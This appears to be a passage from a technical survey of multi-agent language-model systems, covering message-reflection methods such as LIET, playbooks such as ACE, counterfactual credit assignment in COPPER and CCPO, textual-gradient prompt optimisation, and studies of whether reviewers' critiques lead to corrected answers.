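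In an invented example, Alice and Bob have to put two forks and a plate in the dishwasher. Alice writes, "I'm looking for the forks and will tell you if I find anything." Bob doesn't know where she is looking, and he plans to search the kitchen. Bob's reflector detects that Alice also plans to search the kitchen and adds to the list: "Name the room you are searching and suggest a different one to your teammate." Alice's next message is "I found the plate and one fork in the kitchen and will load them. Please look for the other fork in the living room." Bob can now avoid repeating Alice's search.

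Li and colleagues used two benchmarks. In Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH), agents do chores such as setting a table, and the score is the average number of steps they need. In ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport, they carry objects to a goal within a time limit, and the score is the share delivered. The comparison systems were CoELA, which gives each agent separate modules for tasks such as planning and communication; ProAgent, whose agents infer their teammates' intentions; and RoCo, whose agents discuss a joint plan over several turns. These are the C-WAH results for two GPT-4o agents that received descriptions of their surroundings in symbols instead of images:

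| System | Average steps (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| LIET | 40.3 |
| CoELA | 48.4 |
| LIET with a fixed message prompt and no reflection on messages | 49.3 |
| LIET without cost estimates | 52.7 |
| ProAgent | 61.0 |
| RoCo | 64.7 |

Without the reflection on messages, the agents took nine more steps, although they could still talk. The benchmark has only ten test episodes, and Li and colleagues report no margin of error. They built LIET on CoELA's code, yet removing either of its two additions left it slightly slower than CoELA. The two additions may work only in combination, or the differences between these systems may be partly noise. On the transport benchmark, LIET led RoCo by less than two points with GPT-4o.

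The experiment also doesn't show that the list has to evolve, because it didn't test a fixed list of good advice with no reflection. The advice in the published examples is general, such as assigning tasks clearly and sharing discoveries, so a designer could write it into the prompt at the start. Huang and colleagues took this approach with a fuller opening prompt, which beat Self-Refine's revisions.

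*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies less on the receiver's opinion. A language model writes a program that turns agents' observations into messages. In a loop based on Reflexion, the model then analyses data on how well those messages meet a stated objective and revises the program.

### Playbooks kept across tasks

LIET's list is about how to write messages. Other systems keep lessons about the work itself and add them to the context of later tasks. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system, a model rewrites all its notes at each update. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found a serious weakness in this method, which they call "context collapse". In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the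 63.7% of an agent with no notes.

ACE stores lessons as separate entries in a "playbook" and divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model in the main experiments. The Generator reads the playbook and attempts the task. The Reflector studies the record of the attempt and extracts lessons. The Curator turns them into new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often the system has marked it helpful or harmful. The code merges entries with nearly the same meaning and can prune old or unhelpful ones when the playbook grows too long.

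These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.1 after practice on training tasks:

| | AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | FiNER (labelling financial documents) | Formula (financial calculations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Playbook, Reflector sees known answers | 59.4% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| Playbook, Reflector sees no known answers | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |

On AppWorld, the Reflector did not need known answers because it could use whether the agent's code ran as feedback. FiNER provides no such feedback, and the gain nearly disappeared there without known answers. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test itself, again without known answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the score with no playbook.

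The agents achieved the AppWorld gain without extra attempts at the test tasks. Each agent had one attempt per task and made about as many model calls with the playbook as without it. The agents practiced beforehand, making up to five passes over the training tasks. A longer input was not enough on its own to produce the gain, since filling the context with solved training examples raised the score only to 46.0%. The playbook roughly doubled the input, from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens per task, although providers charge less for text they can reuse from one call to the next.

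How ACE stores its lessons seems to matter more than its separate Reflector. Without the Reflector and the repeated passes, the AppWorld score was still 55.1%. In another test, on the easier half of AppWorld, the score was 53.3% with no playbook, 56.9% when the model rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3% when it added separate entries.

### Which lessons are worth keeping?

A year later, *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE on three open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters and reported much less favourable results. Across eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, agents scored 51.2 on average with the complete playbook and 54.4 without one. The same procedure could also produce a good or a bad playbook by chance. In one setting, agents scored 78.4 without a playbook, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three playbooks grown from the same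 tasks in different orders. The worst playbook in the study lowered the score by 69.6 points.

One entry told the agent always to supply an answer when closing an AppWorld task, although many tasks need none. With rules like this in context, the agent gave an unneeded answer in 69.0% of such tasks, up from 37.5%. The counters did not reveal the problem, because the Reflector marked the entry helpful 123 times and never harmful. Every attempt ended with the step that the rule covered, so the Reflector repeatedly reviewed cases where the agent followed the rule and had no evidence of what would have happened without it. When the Reflector received the results of individual tests instead of only a pass or fail, it wrote no such rule.

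Pham and colleagues replaced the counters with a randomised experiment. They sorted each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and ran the agent on practice tasks, including each block with a probability of one half. Then

effect of a block = average success with the block − average success without it

Because the other blocks are included at random, their influence averages out. If a block adds 10 points only when a certain other block is present, its measured effect is 5 points. The effects of single lessons are too small to measure this way. By the paper's formula, 400 pass-or-fail practice attempts give a standard error of up to 5 points, and few single lessons would have an effect that large.

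From each of three separately grown playbooks, the method keeps the blocks with positive effects, up to 40% of the playbook's length. It then tests the shortened playbooks, the complete ones and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and uses whichever option does best. On ACE this scored 67.2. Choosing the best complete playbook, or none, in the same way scored 66.1, so most of the improvement came from testing whole playbooks before use. Cutting a playbook according to the agent's own counters scored 50.9, the same as cutting it at random. Both successful methods need practice tasks that resemble the real work and have a measurable outcome.

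### Reflectors trained to rewrite instructions

The reflectors described so far are ordinary models that follow a prompt. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model specifically to reflect. Their reflector reads the actor's current instructions and the records of three or five attempts, writes an analysis, and produces a complete new set of instructions. The actor then attempts new tasks of the same type, once each. The new instructions replace the old ones, so an earlier lesson is lost unless the reflector copies it over.

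In training, the reflector writes eight candidate sets of instructions, and the actor, whose weights stay fixed, repeats the same tasks with each set. Reinforcement learning then makes the reflector more likely to write instructions like those that scored above the average for the eight. Both roles used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Shalev and colleagues tested the reflector on types of task absent from its training, so that it could not succeed by memorising good instructions. The table gives success rates with three attempts per revision.

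| New type of task | Starting instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object and place it | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| MiniHack: cross a dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% |
| MiniHack: read an item | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% |
| MiniHack: put on an item | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| MiniHack: zap an item | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

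Repeated tries account for part of these gains. Each reflector wrote ten versions of the instructions, and its score is that of the best version, measured on the same fixed set of tasks used to choose it. When the agent had to place two objects, the score of the starting instructions varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. With that much variation, the best of ten scores would be about 10 points above average by chance, which is more than the untrained reflector gained. The trained reflector's advantage over the untrained one is more reliable, because both had ten tries. It scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons across the two batch sizes, though usually by less than 10 points.

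### Do the lessons carry over?

A lesson that helps with one kind of task can distract an agent from another. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ACE and four other memory systems on six benchmarks, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 without access to the correct answers. ACE raised the average score by 2.28 points when it kept a separate playbook for each benchmark, but lowered it by 1.26 points when it used one playbook for a shuffled mixture of all six. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.9% without notes, 67.0% with separate playbooks and 61.9% with the mixed one.

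This is probably because ACE puts its whole playbook into every context. Three systems that retrieve only the notes relevant to the current task gained between 0.7 and 2.2 points on the mixture. These differences are small for a test with 50 tasks per benchmark and three task orders. Even notes about the same task may not help. In *ETA* (2026), an embodied agent succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts with a playbook written for that exact task and in 4 of 30 without it, though chance could easily explain the difference.

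Training a model to write lessons in one environment did not always help in another. Shalev and colleagues took reflectors trained only on MiniHack's grid worlds and tested them on ALFWorld's household tasks. The reflector trained with five attempts per revision beat the untrained model on four of six task types, and raised success at heating and placing an object from 21.9% to 40.6%. The reflector trained with three attempts per revision did worse than the untrained model on all six.

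There is less evidence on how well messages and notes work for new readers. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which improves both the notes and the procedure for writing them, reports that its method loses 4–7% less performance than earlier methods when a weak model uses a strong model's notes. LIET also worked with teams of three and four agents, although its lead over CoELA shrank from 8.1 steps to 3.4. Each team's agents ran on the same model and built their list of advice together, so it remains untested whether advice developed with one partner would help with another.

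## How can a team tell whose reflection helped?

A team usually gets one score for a trial, even when several of its agents used new reflections. If the score goes up, one reflection may have caused the whole improvement while another changed nothing or did harm. Working out how much each reflection contributed is the credit assignment problem. Agents' own opinions about this are unreliable, as Pham and colleagues found when they tested the helpful and harmful counts in ACE's playbooks.

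The problem is more serious when a designer uses the scores to train the reflector. Suppose a coder and a tester each receive a reflection after a failed trial, and the next trial succeeds. If the tester's reflection was only advice to be more careful, rewarding both equally teaches the reflector to write more empty advice. In *Reflective Multi-Agent Collaboration based on Large Language Models*, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that this produces "lazy reflectors", which they designed a system called COPPER to prevent.

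### How COPPER works

COPPER extends the Reflexion loop to a team:

1. The agents act in a fixed order. Each has a written profile that states its role, the actions it may take and any other constraints.
2. After acting, an agent posts what it observed and did to a message pool that every agent can read. Because the pool can outgrow the context, a separate model keeps a running summary of it for each agent.
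3. At the end of the trial, the environment returns a score.
4. If the trial failed, the reflector writes a separate reflection for each agent.
5. The harness adds each reflection to that agent's long-term memory, which holds only the most recent ones, and the team tries again.

The reflector's input for agent i is

reflection for agent i = Reflector(profile of agent i, histories of all agents, score)

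The profile makes the reflection specific to a role. The histories let the reflector trace a failure to its source, for example when a coder's program failed because a planner had misread the task. One reflector serves the whole team, so there is no need to train a separate one for each agent, and it learns from every agent's data. The actors were copies of GPT-3.5. Training changed only the weights of the reflector, LongChat, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

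### The counterfactual reward

To judge one agent's reflection, COPPER runs the next trial again without it and leaves the other agents' reflections in place. Let r be the score of the failed trial, r′ the next score with all reflections, and r′₋ᵢ the next score without agent i's reflection. Bo and colleagues define three quantities:

overall reward = r′ − r

marginal reward = r′₋ᵢ − r

counterfactual reward = overall reward − marginal reward = (r′ − r) − (r′₋ᵢ − r) = r′ − r′₋ᵢ

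The reward for a reflection is the team's next score with all reflections minus its next score without that one. For example, suppose a team scored 0.4, and its next score is 0.9 with all reflections and 0.5 without agent A's. The overall reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the marginal reward is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The old score cancels out when the marginal reward is subtracted from the overall reward, so the reward for A's reflection is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

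The method can give misleading credit when reflections overlap or depend on each other. The table shows three possible outcomes for a team of two whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.9.

| Situation | Score without A's reflection | Score without B's reflection | A's earns | B's earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's does most of the work | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
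| Each is useless without the other | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The faulty median function from earlier sections could easily lead to the middle case. One reflection tells the coder to average the two middle values of an even-length list, and another tells the tester to try such lists. Either might be enough to fix the program, because a failed test would also lead the coder to the error. Neither reflection then gets any credit, although together they raised the score by 0.5. In the last case, they get a total credit of 1.0, twice the actual improvement.

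The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging a member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. If the score would have stayed at 0.4 without either reflection, two redundant reflections would each get a credit of 0.25. But the method requires a run for every combination of reflections, or 2ᴺ runs for N agents. COPPER needs one run with all the reflections and N runs that each leave one out, so ten agents require 11 runs instead of 1,024.

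Bo and colleagues list the extra data needed for training as a limitation, though the finished reflector needs no reruns. The reward is also noisy, because two runs of the same team can differ by chance. Bo and colleagues reduced this noise by having the actors always choose the most likely next word. The reward covers only the next trial, so a reflection gets no credit for helping in later ones.

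Training has three steps. The reflector first learns to imitate reflections that earned a positive counterfactual reward. A small model, GPT-2, then learns to predict the reward from the reflector's prompt and reflection. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the reflector to write reflections with higher predicted rewards and penalizes it for moving too far from the model from the first step.

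### What COPPER achieved

Bo and colleagues tested COPPER on 100 items from each of three benchmarks. Over five trials, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 58 on HotPotQA, from 81 to 96 on the school mathematics of GSM8K, and from 22 to 41 on chess positions with a checkmate in one move. These are relative gains of 31.8%, 18.5% and 86.4%.

The team learned the true score after every trial, so some of the improvement came from further attempts and knowing when to stop. A fairer comparison is with untrained reflectors that had the same advantages. On HotPotQA, the untrained LongChat reached 51 and GPT-3.5 reached 54, compared with COPPER's 58. Training therefore added about seven correct answers, and the trained reflector beat a stronger untrained model by four, though a gap that small could be chance with 100 questions.

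The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, mostly supported the design. Results were worse when Bo and colleagues replaced the counterfactual reward with the team's overall change in score, and when they left out PPO. On HotPotQA and GSM8K, the reflector trained only by imitation led for the first two trials, but the complete system had overtaken it by the fifth. One shared reflector did better than separate ones, probably because it had more training data. Removing the profiles made the results slightly worse. The reflector also worked with GPT-4 actors it had not trained with, with relative gains of 27.7%, 9.0% and 53.3%, and after five trials it performed about as well as GPT-4 did as the reflector.

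### Removing an agent instead of a reflection

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply the same subtraction to whole agents. Their method, CCPO, trains the agents themselves. In the experiments, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To find the Thinker's contribution, the Solver also answers the question alone:

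credit for the Thinker = score of the team − score of the Solver alone

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker earns 1 when the team is right but the Solver alone would have been wrong, 0 when the Solver would have been right anyway, and −1 when the Thinker's reasoning turned the Solver's right answer into a wrong one. With a shared reward, the Thinker would earn 1 for every correct team answer, even when it contributed nothing. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward instead combines the team's result with its own result when working alone.

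A theorem in the paper shows that this subtraction does not bias training. In policy-gradient training, each update makes the text an agent wrote more likely, in proportion to the reward. Let g be the direction of change that makes the text more likely. The shared reward R gives the update g × R, and CCPO gives g × (R − R₋ₖ), where R₋ₖ is the score without agent k. g averages to zero over everything the agent might have written, because the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to one. If R₋ₖ doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, g × R₋ₖ also averages to zero, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

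The condition holds here because the Solver never sees the Thinker's text when it runs alone. It could fail in a debate if the harness deleted one agent's messages but kept the other agents' replies, since those replies would still depend on the deleted text.

The theorem also implies that a shared reward already pushes each agent in the right direction on average, because undeserved rewards cancel out over enough runs. Subtracting the score without the agent helps by reducing noise, so the same progress takes less data. This benefit depends on that score being a better baseline than zero, which Li, Tian and colleagues don't assume is always true. COPPER's imitation step copies every reflection with a positive reward and can't unlearn the useless ones, so undeserved rewards don't cancel out there. That may be why counterfactual rewards also improved COPPER's results when Bo and colleagues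 used imitation alone.

CCPO had mixed results. The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems after training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
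| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

CCPO was ahead on MATH500 for all four models, but by at most 2.2 points, and each result comes from a single run. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so its large swings in both directions are weak evidence. With a different training algorithm, CCPO raised the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from 82.6% to 84.4%, but a shared reward raised it to 87.0%. CCPO also used extra computation to run and score the Solver alone, and the comparisons do not correct for this. The gains may be small partly because GRPO already removes some of the same noise by subtracting the group's average as a baseline.

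Removing the Thinker after training lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models Li, Tian and colleagues tested.

### Training an actor and a critic together

Credit assignment is simpler in a team with one actor and one critic, because a critique exists to improve the next answer. Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, train such a team with a method called DPSDP (direct policy search by dynamic programming). The actor answers a mathematics problem, the critic comments, and the actor revises. An answer earns credit if it is correct, and a critique earns credit if the revision that follows it is correct.

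The system first learns to imitate 381,000 examples of feedback and revisions from larger models. It then samples eight alternatives at each point in a conversation: eight first answers, eight critiques of one answer, and eight revisions after one critique. From each set that contains both, it takes one successful and one unsuccessful alternative. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the successful one more likely relative to the other. After training, the actor gives a first answer and four revisions, and the final answer is the majority vote of the five.

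Yuan and Xie report these results for Ministral-8B on the 500 problems of MATH 500:

| System | First answer | Vote over first answer and four revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| After imitation only | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| DPSDP | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| DPSDP with a critic that only says "right" or "wrong" | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| One model trained for both roles | 57.0% | 59.6% |

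Before training, the revision loop made answers worse. After DPSDP training, it raised accuracy on MATH 500 by 5.0 points. Voting accounts for little of this gain, since a vote over five independent first answers scored 59.2%. The critic's written explanations seem to have added little to its verdicts, since a version that gave only a verdict scored just 1.2 points lower. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, the verdict-only version did better, scoring 90.4% compared with 89.1% for the version with explanations. Revision also had almost no advantage there over a vote on independent answers, which scored 88.9%. A single model trained for both roles did worse than the separate models on MATH 500 but better on GSM8K, where it also scored 90.4%.

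### What DPSDP's theorem guarantees

Yuan and Xie prove that, under two assumptions, an idealised version of DPSDP comes close to the best possible pair of actor and critic. Let J be the expected number of correct answers in a conversation of H turns, π* the best policy and π̂ the trained one. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = O(H × √(C_S × C_A × ε))

The O means "up to a constant factor", which the proof puts at no more than about 2.4. The other symbols come from the assumptions:

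- **Coverage.** The model that generates the training data must sometimes reach every situation the best policy would reach, and sometimes write every reply that a candidate policy might write. C_S is the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the data-generating model reach the same situation. C_A is the largest ratio between the probabilities that a candidate policy and the data-generating model give to the same reply. Both must be finite.
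- **Accurate learning.** For two replies to the same situation, the trained policy implies a difference in value, through how much more or less likely it has made each one. The average squared gap between this difference and the true one, measured on replies from the data-generating model, must be at most ε.

The theorem also requires a suitably small setting for β, which controls how closely training keeps the policy to the original model.

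Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of these numbers. A conversation with one revision has three turns and at most two correct answers. If C_S × C_A is 100 and ε is 0.0001, the trained policy falls short of the best by at most about 0.72 correct answers. If C_S × C_A is 10,000, the bound is 7.2, which is too large to be useful because the shortfall can never exceed 2. Long replies make large ratios likely. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens in a reply 10% more probable than the original model does, the ratio for the whole reply is 1.1²⁰⁰, about 190 million.

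The version that produced the results also differs from the one in the theorem. The ideal algorithm works backward from the last turn and values each critique by how well the newly trained actor would use it. The practical one trains on all turns at once and estimates this value with the original actor, which adds an error term to the bound. Yuan and Xie also used a larger β than the theorem suggests, and they trained with one revision but tested with four. A version closer to the theory did not perform significantly better. These differences may therefore be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover all of them.

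Even the ideal guarantee holds only on average over problems like those in training, so a particular critique may be wrong, and a revision may be no better than the answer it replaces. The coverage assumption fails for any policy that relies on a useful kind of critique that the data-generating model never writes.

### Finding the faulty module in words

The methods so far assign credit with numbers. Another approach is to have a language model read the record of a trial and explain which part of the system went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use this to improve the prompts of systems made of several modules, each a call to a language model with its own prompt. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate systems, which differ only in their prompts, and repeats these steps:

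1. It picks a candidate from the pool, favouring those that do best on at least one validation task.
2. It picks one module to change, taking the modules in turn.
3. It runs the system on a small batch of tasks and records the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with feedback such as compiler errors.
4. A language model reads the record, relates the successes and failures to parts of the module's prompt, and writes a new prompt.
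5. The system runs on the same batch again. If the average score has risen, the new version joins the pool and goes through a larger set of validation tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the reflection as "implicit credit assignment". However, GEPA chooses modules in rotation, so it may rewrite a prompt that had nothing to do with the failure. It then uses a rerun to decide whether to keep the change. Like COPPER's reruns, this changes one part of the system and keeps the rest fixed, but it tests the new prompt and not the explanation behind it, so a wrong diagnosis can still lead to a better prompt that passes.

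GEPA needs little data, partly because a written error message contains more information than a score. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by 6 points on average across six tasks, and by up to 20 points, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task and changed the model's weights, while GEPA changed only the prompts.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, try to find the responsible module directly. Their method, Natural-Language Policy Gradients, records which module's output fed into which. After a failure, a critic works backward from the final module. At each module it reads the output and the comments from later modules, writes a correction if one is needed, and passes comments to the modules before it. In one example, a system was searching for a guitarist but used the broader word "musician" in its second search. Given a correction to be specific, the system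 used "guitarist" instead and got the right answer.

One failure may be a fluke, so NLPG groups identical corrections from different runs and ranks them:

priority = share of the module's runs that support the correction × weight of the failure × critic's confidence

If 6 of 20 runs support a correction, the failure weight is 1 and the critic's confidence is 0.8, the priority is 0.24. This number measures how often the critic blamed a module for the same thing, and Liu and colleagues say it does not estimate the correction's causal effect. To find out whether the corrections work, they test the updated set on separate tasks and keep the old one unless the new one does better.

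NLPG scored higher than GEPA on the three benchmarks they shared. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 59.0%, compared with 51.1% for GEPA and 38.2% for the unimproved system. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 63.3%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of GEPA.

It is less clear whether finding the right module caused the improvement. Removing this part of the method lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, or five of 150 examples, on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions. But NLPG sorts its corrections there by type of instruction instead of by module, so the experiment did not test whether it identifies the faulty module. NLPG also gets help locating faults. On HotPotQA, for instance, the evaluator checks whether the searches found the documents on the benchmark's list of relevant documents. The result can determine which modules are eligible for correction, but most real tasks have no such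 list.

### Is a "textual gradient" a gradient?

NLPG takes its backward pass from *TextGrad* (2024), which imitates backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network. A language model comments on the final output, then works backward through the system, commenting on each earlier part based on how later parts used it and the comments on those parts. The comments are called "textual gradients", and rewriting a prompt in response to them corresponds to a gradient step.

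Calculus guarantees that a small enough step against a real gradient reduces the error. Suppose a system computes y = 2x and its error is L = y². At x = 3, y is 6 and the error is 36. The error changes 12 times as fast as y, and y changes twice as fast as x, so by the chain rule the error changes 24 times as fast as x. Moving x against this gradient with a step size of 0.01 takes it to 2.76 and cuts the error to about 30.5. The guarantee doesn't extend to large steps. With a step size of 0.25, x moves to −3 and the error is still 36.

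These properties of derivatives don't carry over to text. A comment is a model's opinion about what would help, and it may be wrong. The chain rule combines the derivatives of each part of a system into a derivative for the first part, but no theorem shows that sensible comments on each part combine into good advice about the first. There is also no step size, because advice such as "test even-length lists" can't be applied in small fractions. Liu and colleagues state that their symbol for a textual gradient does not stand for a numerical derivative.

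Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether textual gradients behave like real ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. If the comments worked like gradients, training on wrong answers should have made the prompts worse, but it did not significantly lower accuracy in any of 24 comparisons. Half of these comparisons had only five runs per setting, so they could have missed a real effect. Long training on a few examples also did not cause overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones.

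This is probably because the comments mostly encouraged general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping to the required format, which don't depend on the correct answer to any one question. Copying the structure of backpropagation made little difference either. A chain of separate comments worked better than a single request for a better prompt on the logic puzzles, but not on the other two tasks.

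One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles came from a critic's mistake. The puzzles ask which characters are telling the truth, and the answer is sometimes "unknown". The critic wrongly claimed that a puzzle with that answer had a definite solution, and the resulting prompt included the false rule that every puzzle has one. Accuracy still rose, because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

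Melcer and colleagues also studied the effect of testing new prompts on separate questions before adopting them. On the logic puzzles, writing five new prompts at each step and keeping the best one if it beat the old prompt gave significantly better results than adopting each new prompt untested. Testing a single new prompt at each step gave no significant improvement, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having more prompts to choose from.

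## Does a correct critique lead to a corrected answer?

A critique leads to a corrected answer only if the reviewer detects the error, the next answer changes (uptake), and the new answer is right (repair). Suppose a reviewer correctly reports that the median function from earlier sections fails on lists of even length. If the coder resubmits the same function, there is detection without uptake. If the coder replaces `//` with `/`, there is uptake without repair, because the program crashes. Final accuracy doesn't distinguish these failures, so researchers have begun to measure the steps separately.

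### A precise reviewer with little influence

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, tested four procedures on 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics with ten levels of difficulty. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b played every agent and also served as the evaluator, comparing each submitted answer with the known one.

- **One attempt.** A single agent answers once.
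- **Retries.** A single agent can submit up to three answers. After a wrong one, it receives the verdict and a hint.
- **Pipeline.** A planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it for submission or sends it back with advice. The team can also submit up to three answers and receives the same kind of feedback.
- **Discussion.** Three peers work on one shared answer. Before each turn, all three state their confidence and may propose an answer, and the harness picks one to speak. The team submits the shared answer only when all three approve it, again up to three times.

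| Procedure | First submission right | Right in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

On the two easiest levels, the teams gained at most about 2 points over the single agent with retries. On levels 6 to 9, they gained 10 to 20 points. The pipeline used about 5.5 million tokens for each additional problem it solved compared with the retrying agent. A later section covers whether one agent could use that budget equally well.

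Discussion scored 4.0 points higher than the pipeline, although the pipeline's reviewer had higher precision. Precision is the share of objections that were to wrong answers, and recall is the share of wrong answers that received an objection.

| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Recall | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Uptake: wrong answers that changed right after an objection | 33.6% | 93.5% |
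| Changed answers that were then right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Repair: wrong answers put right after an objection | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers that stayed right after a false alarm | 92.1% | 70.8% |

The repair rate is the product of the two rates above it:

repair = uptake × share of changed answers that are right

For the pipeline this gives 0.336 × 0.151 = 0.051, and for discussion 0.935 × 0.306 = 0.286. If the pipeline had changed its answers as often as discussion did, but with its own success rate, its repair rate would have been 0.935 × 0.151, or about 14%, which is nearly three times its actual rate but only half of discussion's. Low uptake and poor revisions therefore both contributed substantially to the pipeline's low repair rate.

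The measure of uptake is fairly crude because it counts any change in the answer, whether or not the change follows the advice. It also partly reflects the rules of each procedure. In discussion, a peer who objects can replace the shared answer directly, while the pipeline's reviewer can only send advice to an executor that may ignore it.

### Was the critique itself correct?

Yang and colleagues count an objection as useful if the answer it criticizes is wrong. The reviewer's diagnosis and proposed fix may still be mistaken, as one of their published examples shows.

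The problem is to find the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded, which is 1 + 1/2²⁰²⁰. The executor answered 1, and the reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work. It then told the team to change the answer to √(1 + 1/2²⁰¹⁹), which is also wrong. The pipeline submitted 1 anyway and failed.

Yang and colleagues present this as a case of good advice that the pipeline failed to use. However, the reviewer's value was also wrong, so adopting it would have replaced one wrong answer with another. The square of the correct value is 1 + 1/2²⁰¹⁹ + 1/2⁴⁰⁴⁰, so the reviewer's square root is slightly too small.

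In their example of a successful discussion, the critique got the team to adopt a solution that one of its members already had. The task was to find every possible final number after repeatedly replacing pairs of numbers from 1 to 1,024 with their differences. The shared answer listed the even numbers up to 1,024. A peer who had proposed the correct answer in the opening poll, before any critique, changed the upper limit to 1,022. The others approved the change, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

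Better starting answers may also explain some of discussion's overall lead. Over a whole attempt, the pipeline repaired 11.0% of wrong answers and spoiled 3.5% of right ones, for a net gain of 5.8 points. Discussion repaired 25.7% and spoiled 6.5%, for a net gain of 6.7 points. Zhang's formula from the first section implies that about 36% of the pipeline's answers were right before review, compared with 59% of discussion's. Part of that difference arises because the pipeline made more retries, which fall on harder problems. Still, review gave discussion only a slightly larger net gain, so review is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

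### Attempts to make the solver listen

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline on all 4,181 problems. In one, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. In the other, the harness put the reviewer's advice in the executor's working context, next to the current answer, instead of in a separate advice field. The paper reports two uptake figures for each variant.

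| | Right in the end | Wrong answers left unchanged over an attempt | Uptake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Required acknowledgement | 82.5% | 79.2% | 17.5% or 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Advice in the working context | 86.3% | 69.8% | 22.7% or 24.7% | 4.4% |
| Discussion | 89.2% | 26.2% | 93.5% | 28.6% |

Requiring an acknowledgement made everything worse. The executor could satisfy the new instruction by writing the sentence and then repeating its old answer.

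Putting the advice in the working context worked better than requiring an acknowledgement, and final accuracy was 1.1 points (about 46 problems) higher than in the original pipeline. But uptake and repair were both lower, so greater uptake can't be a simple explanation of the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change helped the team solve some problems before the stage where uptake is measured. The remaining problems would then be harder, which would lower the measured rates.

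More rounds of review also brought the pipeline's score to 86.3%, using about 557,000 tokens per problem. With the extra rounds, the share of false alarms that turned a correct answer into a wrong one rose from 8.3% to 18.3%.

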